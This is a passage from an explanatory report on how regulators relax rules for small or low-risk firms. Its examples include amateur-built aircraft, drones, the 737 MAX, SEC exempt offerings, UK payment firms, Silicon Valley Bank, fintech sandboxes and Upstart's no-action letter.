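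Some of those losses of control may still result from the lack of a type certificate, which requires proof that an aircraft handles safely. Many buyers of used amateur-built aircraft do not even receive a manual describing how theirs behaves. The FAA was not required to check that the builder had completed the test flights. The NTSB recommended such a check. It also recommended a documented test of the fuel system, which it expected to prevent many of the engine failures. Either measure would cost far less than a type certificate.

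A later study, *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), gives more weight to construction faults. It examined fatal accidents from 1989 to 2023 and found that equipment failure caused twice as large a share of them in amateur-built aeroplanes as in certified ones. Airframe failures were the largest group, and mistakes by the builder or manufacturer contributed to 55 per cent of those. But equipment failure causes only a small minority of general aviation accidents, so even with this doubling, other causes account for most of the fourfold gap.

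The record has since improved. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents amateur builders, reported in *Experimental category aircraft safety record at all-time best* (2024) that amateur-built aircraft had 29 fatal accidents in the fiscal year to September 2024. That was about a quarter fewer than a decade earlier. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 195 fatal accidents across general aviation in the same year, so amateur-built aircraft accounted for about 15 per cent, down from 21 per cent in 2011. *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), the newsletter of the GAJSC, a joint safety committee of government and industry, reports 29 again in fiscal 2025. These counts are not adjusted for hours flown, so they cannot show whether the fourfold gap has narrowed. Amateur-built aeroplanes have 15 per cent of the fatal accidents but make up roughly 10 per cent of aircraft,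 so they remain the riskier group.

### Drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies rules that sort drone flights into three categories, since drones usually carry nobody and cannot be sorted by seats. Flights in the open category need no advance permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, and keep away from crowds. Flights beyond those limits usually belong to the specific category, in which the operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as carrying passengers or flying a large drone over a crowd, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

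Operators in the specific category commonly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. Take a drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, that inspects a power line beyond the pilot's sight. It flies at 100 metres in uncontrolled airspace, over farmland with about 40 people per square kilometre. Under version 2.5 of the method, the assessment runs as follows:

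1. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the density of the population. This flight scores 4.
2. The operator subtracts points for protective measures. A parachute with adequate proof that it softens the impact removes one point, which leaves 3.
3. The operator grades the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft from *a* to *d*. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace over countryside gets a *b*.
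4. A grid combines the two results into one of six assurance levels. A 3 and a *b* give level II.

The level determines how much proof the operator must supply about matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design. At level II, the operator can mostly just declare that it complies. Without the parachute, the flight would reach level III, so an operator can reduce its paperwork by buying a safety device.

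If the same drone, with its parachute, flies over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the ground score rises to 5 and the air risk to *c*. This puts the flight at level IV, for which EASA itself verifies the design. Over a city district with 30,000 people per square kilometre, the flight reaches level V and the drone needs a type certificate. The requirements rise because more people are below, even though the drone and its maker are the same in all three places. The operator's size does not affect the calculation.

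American rules have relied more on case-by-case permission. Part 107 has covered commercial drones of up to 55 pounds since 2016. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate, but the pilot must pass a test and generally keep the drone in sight. To fly a drone out of sight, an operator usually needs an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, and must persuade the FAA that other precautions will keep the flight safe.

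Waivers work well for unusual flights, but flights beyond the pilot's sight are now common. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* cites a government audit that counted 26,870 approvals for such flights in 2023, and describes the approval process as slow and unpredictable. That uncertainty may burden a small operator more than the safety measures do.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace most of these individual decisions with standing rules, called Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Makers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards, much as light-sport makers do. Operators with small fleets could get a simple permit, while larger operators would need a certificate and a formal system for managing safety. For parcel delivery, the permit would cover up to 100 active drones. This limit favours small operators, but it also restricts exposure, since more drones in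 the air put more people at risk.

The proposal would also shift some of the burden to other pilots, because crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened public comment on that part in January 2026, and congressional auditors later identified gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. The FAA had missed Congress's deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Operators still need individual approval until the agency publishes the rule.

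### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two other ways of making certification cheaper mainly help established companies. The first is to have an aircraft approved as a changed version of an older type. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, it applied to amend the 737's original type certificate, obtained in 1967, instead of seeking a new one. A changed aircraft must in principle meet current standards, but its maker can keep older ones for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had avoided a modern standard for cockpit alerts in this way, after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

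A newcomer has no certificate of its own to amend and cannot amend a rival's. This makes the aviation route less open to newcomers than the 510(k) route for medical devices, which lets a firm rely on an earlier device whoever made it. The safety argument for amending certificates is that years of service reveal faults that tests may miss, but that experience provides little evidence about new parts.

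The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessor. Boeing wanted pilots of the older model to be able to switch without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, which a US House committee later made public, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training.

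The second arrangement is delegation, in which the FAA authorises a company's own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything, and the maker's engineers know the design best. But those engineers also depend on the maker for their pay. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. The FAA gives this authority to organisations with a suitable record, so a new firm must wait for the agency's engineers or hire approved consultants.

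Early in the MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not.

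MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 a false reading caused it to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing another 157. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States.

A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because the FAA could have delegated the same checks either way. But the amended certificate gave Boeing a reason to make the MAX seem as familiar as possible, and delegation left the FAA fewer chances to notice what was new.

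Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the agency individually approves the makers' employees who act on its behalf. It cannot delegate certain critical design work until it has reviewed the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also directed the FAA to reconsider its rule on changed aircraft, but makers can still amend old certificates.

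The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any more airliners without a modern cockpit alert system. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the two years ended. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that the MAX fleet receive extra safety equipment.

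## Which financial products may small firms sell under lighter rules?

Financial regulators also relax their rules according to who bears the risk. In the United States, a company that raises money by selling shares or bonds must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption, as the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) explains. To register, the company files a long description of its business, risks, managers and finances, with audited accounts. SEC staff can delay the sale until the disclosure is complete, but a company with a hopeless business can still register if it describes the business honestly.

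Registration is still too expensive for a company that hopes to raise $2 million. The IPO Task Force, an industry group whose 2011 report helped shape the law on new listings, surveyed chief executives and put the average cost of regulatory compliance at $2.5 million for going public and $1.5 million a year afterwards.

### Exempt offerings

Each exemption replaces some or all of the disclosure with a limit on who may buy, how much the company may raise or how much each buyer may put in. The main routes, as the SEC's *Overview of Amended Capital-Raising Exemptions* lists them, are these:

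| Route | Most a company can raise in 12 months | Who may buy | What the company files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation D, Rule 506(b) | No limit | Accredited investors and up to 35 other sophisticated ones; no public advertising | A short notice |
| Regulation D, Rule 506(c) | No limit | Accredited investors only, with checks on their status; advertising allowed | A short notice |
| Regulation D, Rule 504 | $10 million | Anyone, with advertising allowed only in some cases | A short notice |
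| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million | Anyone | An offering statement with two years of accounts |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million | Anyone, but most people face a limit on what they invest | The same with audited accounts, then regular reports |
| Crowdfunding | $5 million | Anyone, through a registered website, with a limit on what most people invest | Two years of accounts, then annual reports |

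An accredited investor is usually a person with an income above $200,000 (or $300,000 with a spouse) or a net worth above $1 million, excluding the family home. The Supreme Court gave the reasoning in 1953, when it held that private sales are exempt if the buyers can fend for themselves. The largest private companies use Rule 506 to raise billions, so it is not really a small-firm exemption.

The SEC set the income and wealth figures in the 1980s and never raised them with inflation, so the exemption has grown without anyone deciding to widen it. SEC staff estimated that about 2 per cent of American households qualified in 1983 and 18.5 per cent in 2022. In September the SEC (2026) asked for comment on widening it deliberately, by letting people qualify through an exam or certain professional credentials. The exam would have roughly 75 questions, take two hours and cost about $100 (Hunter,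 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*). It would test whether investors understand a risk, but the wealth rule also roughly checks whether they could afford to lose the money. Someone with modest savings could pass the exam and then lose all of those savings on one company.

Crowdfunding rules limit how much people can invest based on their income or net worth. In any 12 months, someone with an income of $60,000 and a net worth of $40,000 may put 5 per cent of the larger figure, or $3,000, into all crowdfunding offerings combined, which is also the most she can lose on those investments. Under Regulation A's second tier, the limit is 10 per cent, or $6,000, but it applies to each offering separately, so she could legally lose $60,000 on ten of them. Companies and websites can generally take her word for her income.

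The caps on what companies may raise have grown quickly. In 2017, the limit was $1.07 million for crowdfunding and $50 million for Regulation A (SEC, 2017). People in the industry now want a $20 million cap for crowdfunding, and Alois (2026) reports in *There Are Other Changes Needed If Reg CF Funding Cap Is Raised* that participants at a recent meeting of the SEC's small-business committee firmly supported the idea. A higher cap would let a bad offering reach more investors without increasing the maximum each could lose.

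### Fraud and losses

Nobody knows what share of their money investors lose in exempt offerings. By SEC estimates, companies raised about $2.7 trillion through exempt offerings in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion through registered ones. Most of the exempt money came through private placements, whose sellers file at most a short notice around the time of the first sale and never have to tell the SEC whether the business survived. Enforcement cases provide examples of fraud, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because they include only detected frauds.

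The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million from private investors, and the SEC charged it in 2018 with a years-long fraud. The media owner Rupert Murdoch alone lost more than $100 million. These investors were deceived despite their wealth, though most could absorb the loss. Limits on who may buy a company's shares do not protect the people who use its products. Theranos sold tests to the public, and in 2016 it voided two years of results from its own machines.

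Longfin sold shares to the public under Regulation A in 2017 and listed on Nasdaq. Its share price soared after it announced a move into cryptocurrency. The SEC later alleged that about 90 per cent of its revenue for that year was fake. In 2019 Nasdaq began to require two years of operating history from companies that list through Regulation A.

Known crowdfunding frauds are much smaller. The SEC brought its first crowdfunding fraud case in 2021, against the people behind two property ventures that had together raised about $1.9 million. But there was little money to steal, since the whole American crowdfunding market raised only $62 million in 2019.

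Evidence on business failure is better in Britain, where companies must file public accounts. *Does Success Bring Success?* (Signori and Vismara, 2018) followed 212 companies that raised money on the website Crowdcube between 2011 and 2015 and found that 10 per cent had failed. Some had been trading for only a year or two since raising the money, so the eventual figure must be higher. *Equity Crowdfunding, Shareholder Structures, and Firm Performance* (Walthoff-Borm, Vanacker and Collewaert, 2018) found that crowdfunded companies failed 8.5 times as often as similar companies that had not used crowdfunding, but applied for 3.4 times as many patents.

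Light disclosure may not be the reason for that gap, because companies often turn to crowdfunding after banks and venture capitalists have refused them, and some of these would have failed under any rules. Either way, ordinary investors are buying unusually risky shares, so the limit on how much each may invest is probably their most important protection.

### Newly listed companies

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 created a temporary status, "emerging growth company", that lets firms with annual revenue below $1.235 billion go public with less disclosure. A company can keep the status for five financial years after listing. According to the SEC's *Emerging Growth Companies*, a company loses it early if its revenue reaches that figure, if it issues more than $1 billion in debt within three years, or if its shares become valuable enough to put it in the top reporting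 tier.

While the relief lasts, the company can publish less about executives' pay and provide two years of audited accounts instead of three when it lists. It also does not need an outside auditor's opinion on its internal financial controls, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. Because the revenue limit is above a billion dollars, the category covers most companies that go public, including many that are not small.

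The Act seems to have brought more companies to the stock market. *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimates that the Act added 21 listings a year, a 25 per cent increase. Many of the extra companies were in biotechnology, and these made particular use of provisions that let a company file its papers confidentially and sound out investors before listing. Those provisions reduce the risk of a failed listing without removing much disclosure from the final prospectus.

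There is less evidence that thinner disclosure saves companies money. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, studied 312 emerging growth companies and found no fall in their legal, accounting or underwriting fees. The companies' shares also sold at a larger discount to their first-day trading price, as one would expect if investors wanted compensation for knowing less. The larger discount appeared only among the bigger companies that the Act had made newly eligible.

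In May 2026 the SEC proposed to extend similar relief to most public companies (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka 2026, *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*). A company would face the full rules only if its publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years running and it had been reporting for at least five years. About 81 per cent of public companies would get the lighter duties, though the SEC points out that the other 19 per cent account for 93.5 per cent of the market's publicly held value. The SEC also accepts that auditors' opinions on internal controls make accounts more reliable, but nearly 27 per cent of companies would no longer need one.

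The law professor Georgiev (2026) objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would turn a temporary on-ramp designed by Congress into the permanent default. He also found that the five-year rule would help some very large companies. GE Vernova, an energy business with 75,000 employees and publicly held shares worth $144 billion, separated from General Electric in 2024. It already follows the full rules and pays for the auditor's opinion, but it would drop back into the lighter tier because its own reporting history is too short. This example is hard to answer because the company is neither small nor inexperienced. Someone whose savings are in one of the smaller companies would also take little comfort from the 93.5 per cent figure.

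### Small payment firms in Britain

In the UK, a firm that transfers money for customers normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but it can register as a small payment institution instead if it handles no more than €3 million a month on average. The FCA's *PERG 15.4 Small payment institutions, agents and exempt bodies* (2021) adds that such a firm may not offer services that read customers' bank accounts or start payments from them. Small issuers of electronic money, such as prepaid balances, may have no more than €5 million outstanding on average, according to *UK Small EMI and Small PI License in 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Crassula.

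The most important difference is in safeguarding, which means keeping customers' money separate from the firm's own so that customers can get it back if the firm fails. Small e-money institutions must follow the FCA's safeguarding rules, but small payment institutions can choose whether to. The FCA tightened these rules in May 2026, and they now include annual audits, monthly reports and daily checks (Financier Worldwide, *Safeguarding overhaul*).

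The volume limit keeps the possible loss down. A firm that moves €3 million a month and takes two days to complete each transfer holds about €200,000 at a time. An e-money firm can hold balances for months, which is a good reason to treat it more strictly. But customers who lose money when a small payment firm fails cannot claim on the national compensation scheme. Safeguarding has also often worked badly, even where it applies. Among payment and e-money firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023, the FCA found an average shortfall of 65 per cent in the money owed to customers.

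The limit also lags behind growth because it uses a 12-month average. A firm that handles €1 million a month for nine months and €8 million a month for the next three averages €2.75 million a month, so it still counts as small. The FCA separately runs a sandbox for testing new financial products.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A rule based on average size also delayed stricter treatment for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023. This case concerns a firm's soundness rather than a product's approval. Regulators had licensed SVB as a bank decades earlier, and its size affected how closely they supervised it and how large a cushion it had to keep against losses and withdrawals.

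After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise that threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little risk to the financial system. A 2018 law raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019, under an approach it called tailoring, the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest duties to most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

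SVB grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Most of its customers were technology companies and their investors, and 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit (Once 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and tried to raise capital. Depositors withdrew about $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The government protected all depositors, insured or not, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund initially estimated at $20 billion.

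Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review, published that April (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Fed first blamed the bank's managers. The second and third causes it gave were that supervisors underestimated the problems and were slow to make the bank fix those they did find. The fourth was the Fed's own tailoring, which it said had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. According to Smith, Masters and colleagues, Barr also wrote that the failure affected the wider system in ways the tailoring framework did not account for.

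One of the rules that tailoring lifted would have required SVB to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9 per cent short of this in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. A visible breach might have forced the managers to act sooner. But the required assets would not have covered withdrawals of $140 billion in two days. According to the review, as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". Annual stress tests might not have helped either, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall.

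Critics of the review blame supervision and management. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Fed's procedures often did not make clear when examiners should escalate a concern, which could have delayed forceful action. The Fed commissioned a second review from the consulting firm Starling. In her September 2026 summary of it, Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, said that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, that they felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and that tailoring did not cause the delay.

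The Fed has not released the full Starling report, so outsiders cannot check how it reached that last conclusion. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history, and *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) still blames the Fed's decisions. Even if Bowman is right about the delay, her finding doesn't settle whether the lighter liquidity rules let the bank become so fragile. The evidence for poor management and slow supervision is strong. Tailoring probably made matters worse, but nobody has shown that the old rules would have saved the bank.

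The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay* makes a narrower criticism of how long a growing bank had to move between tiers. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in late 2020, but the Fed used a four-quarter average, so the bank did not enter the new category until mid-2021. It then had more time to prepare for several requirements, and its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

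## What does a regulatory sandbox do, and does it help small firms?

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product on real customers under supervision, usually for a few months, whereas the lighter rules for small British payment firms last as long as the firm stays small. The FCA opened the first sandbox in 2016. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, and several AI laws now also provide for sandboxes. Two studies have compared British participants with other firms. One found that participants raised more money after entering, while the other found no such gain. Neither measured whether customers were better or worse off.

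### How the British sandbox works

Firms of any size can apply, and the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five tests. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and be meant for British customers. It must differ clearly from what is already on sale. It must promise consumers some benefit, such as a lower price or better security. The firm must be ready, with a testing plan, enough money for the trial and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. It must also need the sandbox's help. A firm that already has its own supervisor at the FCA, or a large compliance staff, is less likely to pass this last test, which therefore favours small firms.

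The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes what happens next:

1. The sandbox team decides within two to three weeks whether the application can go further. Firms that it turns down cannot appeal.
2. A panel of senior officials makes the final decision, usually after another 8 to 12 weeks.
3. An accepted firm gets a case officer and has about four weeks to prepare. If the trial involves a regulated activity, the firm also applies for restricted authorisation, which permits only what the testing plan covers.
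4. The trial runs for about six months.
5. The firm submits a final report within three months of finishing. To go on selling without the restrictions, it applies to have them removed.

The first four steps take nine or ten months, plus any extra time for authorisation. The young firm in the earlier worked example had cash for eighteen months, so it would spend more than half of it on these steps, though it might earn a little from its first customers.

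The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool in the sandbox's first year. The requirements are proportionate to the trial, and the FCA may cap the number or type of customers. But the FCA says the firm pays the same fee as for full authorisation and must still show that it is competent and can get enough funding. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports a survey of participants, most of whom found the authorisation process daunting.

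The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* lists several other tools. Officials can give a firm individual guidance on how they would interpret a rule in its trial. They can waive or modify the FCA's own rules if these are too difficult to meet in a short test, but they cannot set aside national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable, the FCA can promise in writing not to discipline the firm over the trial. The promise lasts only until the trial ends, and customers can still sue.

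Some safeguards apply to every trial, and the FCA adds others to suit the product. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can close the trial at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover those loans. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds of lost funds. When firms tested automated financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked it, and in one trial customers were told not to act on the advice until a second message confirmed that it was suitable.

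The FCA does not let firms use its sandbox to test taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running certain trading venues. In the sandbox's first year, some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance but could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. They could instead act as intermediaries for an established insurer. A sandbox therefore does little to help a small firm whose main barrier is a large capital requirement.

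Some barriers are outside the regulator's control. Nine of the first 50 firms accepted never started a trial, for reasons that included failing to secure a partner. Other firms had to change their plans because banks would not give them accounts.

### How many firms get in

Figures that the FCA (2026) released under freedom of information law show how selective the sandbox has become:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
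|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2023 | 128 | 6 | 5% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The recent shares may rise a little, because firms can now apply at any time and some cases may have been undecided when the FCA counted. The low numbers after 2021 show that a regulator can keep a sandbox open while helping very few firms. In the latest year, applications nearly tripled while the number of places stayed about the same. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the two most common reasons for refusal were that the applicant didn't need support (59 per cent of refusals) and that it wasn't innovative enough (58 per cent). Many applicants failed on both.

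According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, 87 per cent of firms that applied in 2025 to the sandbox or to a sister advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten staff. The FCA now often rejects payment and money-transfer products as too conventional, although it accepted many in the sandbox's first year. A small firm rejected for this reason gets no help from the sandbox, even though an ordinary licence costs it as much as it costs a small firm with a novel product.

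Larger firms can also win places. In February 2026 the FCA chose four of 20 applicants for a trial of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) lists Revolut, which has tens of millions of customers, among the four. Including Revolut makes sense if the aim is to test the FCA's proposed rules, but it doesn't help small firms.

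### Singapore's faster version

Singapore opened a sandbox in 2016 with conditions tailored to each firm, then added a faster one in 2019 for low-risk products that could be tested under standard conditions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2019) set a 21-day target for decisions. The regulator checks only whether the people behind the firm are fit and proper and whether the product uses technology in a new and useful way. The faster sandbox at first covered insurance brokers and organised markets. Trials can last up to nine months, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019), and firms report on their progress every two months.

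Singapore saves time partly by giving customers less protection. Before signing up, customers must acknowledge in writing that the product may be withdrawn and that they cannot use the financial industry's dispute resolution scheme. The regulator also tells firms to warn customers that it is unlikely to inspect a firm on site without a particular reason, and that it does not supervise firms with a full exemption from licensing.

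Few firms have used any of these routes. Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* (2025) records that Singapore had accepted 19 firms since 2016, of which 15 obtained licences and one of those later closed. A third version, Sandbox Plus, had accepted no firms, mostly because applicants proposed technology already in use in the country. The median wait for a decision across the sandboxes was about three months. A sandbox trial can apparently lead to a licence, but a programme that admits about two firms a year cannot do much for small firms in general.

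### Upstart's no-action letter

American regulators have sometimes used a simpler tool, the no-action letter, in which an agency tells a company that it does not currently intend to act against it over a particular practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first in September 2017 to Upstart, whose software helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Upstart used information beyond ordinary credit records, such as a borrower's education and employment history. A model that uses such information can discriminate unlawfully even if no one intends it to. According to the law firm Manatt, Upstart told the CFPB that uncertainty about the law had made it wary of marketing its loans more widely.

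In the letter, CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart shared data on its applicants, its decisions and its efforts to protect borrowers. The letter lasted three years, covered only the model Upstart had described, and did not endorse that model.

Upstart reported in 2019 that its model approved 27 per cent more loans at interest rates averaging 16 per cent lower, according to Banking Dive. Borrowers with slightly weak credit scores were about twice as likely to be approved, and the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no gaps that called for further analysis (RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019)). But a law firm that monitored Upstart's lending found significantly lower approval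 rates for Black applicants than for white ones (American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). The law firm said the gap was not unusual and did not by itself prove a violation, but recommended a less discriminatory model.

The CFPB renewed the letter in 2020 on condition that Upstart report significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it planned to add many new variables. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them, so Upstart asked to end the letter early, explaining that it needed to keep its models up to date while the economy was changing quickly. The agency agreed. The letter covered a model that Upstart no longer wanted to use unchanged, and the same problem is likely to arise with any product whose maker updates it every few weeks.

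The letter also did not limit Upstart to a small number of customers. Banks made 1.3 million loans through Upstart in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. An FCA trial would have limited how many borrowers a bad model could affect, while the American arrangement relied on data sharing and outside monitoring to catch problems in a model already operating at full scale.

### Do participants raise more money?

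The most encouraging evidence comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which followed 56 firms from the first five British cohorts between early 2014 and mid-2019. Firms entered the sandbox at different times, so the study could compare those already inside with those that would enter later. This is fairer than a comparison with ordinary start-ups, because the FCA had judged all 56 worth accepting.

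After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital than firms still waiting to enter, or $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1 per cent average. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and had faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15 per cent.

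The 15 per cent figure is not strictly a percentage change, and it depends partly on the unit of money. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the study added 1 to every amount before taking logs. If firms closed 50 per cent more deals at the same average size, they would raise about 50 per cent more money. Models that treat the zeros differently also gave positive results, so the direction of the finding does not depend on adding 1.

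By early 2022, 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 per cent of the matched firms. A sandbox firm's chance of receiving a patent in any quarter rose from 0.8 per cent before entry to 1.6 per cent afterwards.

Cornelli and colleagues suggest two reasons why entering a sandbox would help a firm raise money. First, investors know little about a young firm and are reassured when a regulator is watching it. Consistent with this, the gains were larger for younger and smaller firms, and for money from investors who were foreign or had not backed the firm before. Second, the case officer's advice saves the firm legal costs and helps it avoid mistakes. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained only about half as much, presumably because they needed less advice.

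*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. It separated the advantages that firms accepted by the FCA already had from any improvement after they entered. Sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 at similar firms outside, and raised money in 17 per cent of quarters, compared with 13 per cent. But they were already ahead before they entered. They raised money in 20 per cent of quarters before entry and 16 per cent afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

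The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their funding sample. Their main estimate is a fall of about 1 percentage point after entry, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 6, which includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. The studies also used different data and adjusted for firms' ages differently. A modest funding gain remains plausible but unproven.

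### How much is selection?

Selection probably explains much of the difference in survival. The FCA accepts firms with a promising product, a tested plan and money for a trial, so they would probably survive more often than other firms even if the sandbox did nothing. Matching firms by age, location and industry cannot remove that advantage, because the FCA chose them using detailed applications that the researchers have not read.

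The funding result is harder to explain in this way, since it also appears when accepted firms are compared only with one another. But the timing of entry is not random, because the FCA wants firms that are ready to launch, and such firms usually need money. Some may also postpone a funding round until they can tell investors that they have been accepted. Funding would then jump after entry and later fade, as it did in the study, even if the sandbox changed only when firms raised money and not how much they raised. Cornelli and colleagues tested for several such problems, including whether firms raised unusual amounts just before entry, but acknowledge that they cannot rule them all out.

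Hellmann and colleagues found clearer signs of a benefit to firms outside the sandbox. More start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after one of its firms entered the sandbox, and more existing start-ups raised money a year after entry. One possible reason is that competitors can copy what the regulator has accepted. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same answer. The first maker of a new kind of medical device similarly makes the regulatory process easier for its rivals.

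This evidence is also tentative, because interest in an industry could bring more firms to the sandbox and, soon afterwards, more start-ups to the market. If the spillover is real, the FCA could spread the benefit cheaply by publishing what it learns from each trial, which would also help the small firms it turns away.

### What happened to customers?

Money raised is a poor guide to safety, as the Theranos case showed. Cornelli and colleagues say they could not measure the sandbox's effect on consumers because too little time had passed and they had no systematic data on the participating firms' customers.

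The FCA's first-year review reports some favourable results. In one trial, customers who used a savings app saved significantly more than a comparison group. In another, a firm sent pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5 to 50 per cent better than the best alternative. The review says that every trial followed the standard safeguards, but gives no figures for complaints or losses. It also covers only the trial period, when a case officer was watching and customer numbers were low. A product could do more harm after the restrictions end, and nobody has published a comparison of complaints about former sandbox firms and other firms. The absence of a known disaster is only mildly reassuring, because few disasters would be expected among so few customers.

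### Trials of medical products

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 for medical devices that use AI. It chose five technologies for a pilot, which ended in spring 2025, and seven for a second phase. One of the first five, from Philips, drafted the concluding summary of a radiology report. Another answered doctors' questions using official treatment guidelines, and the pilot tested how often it made things up.

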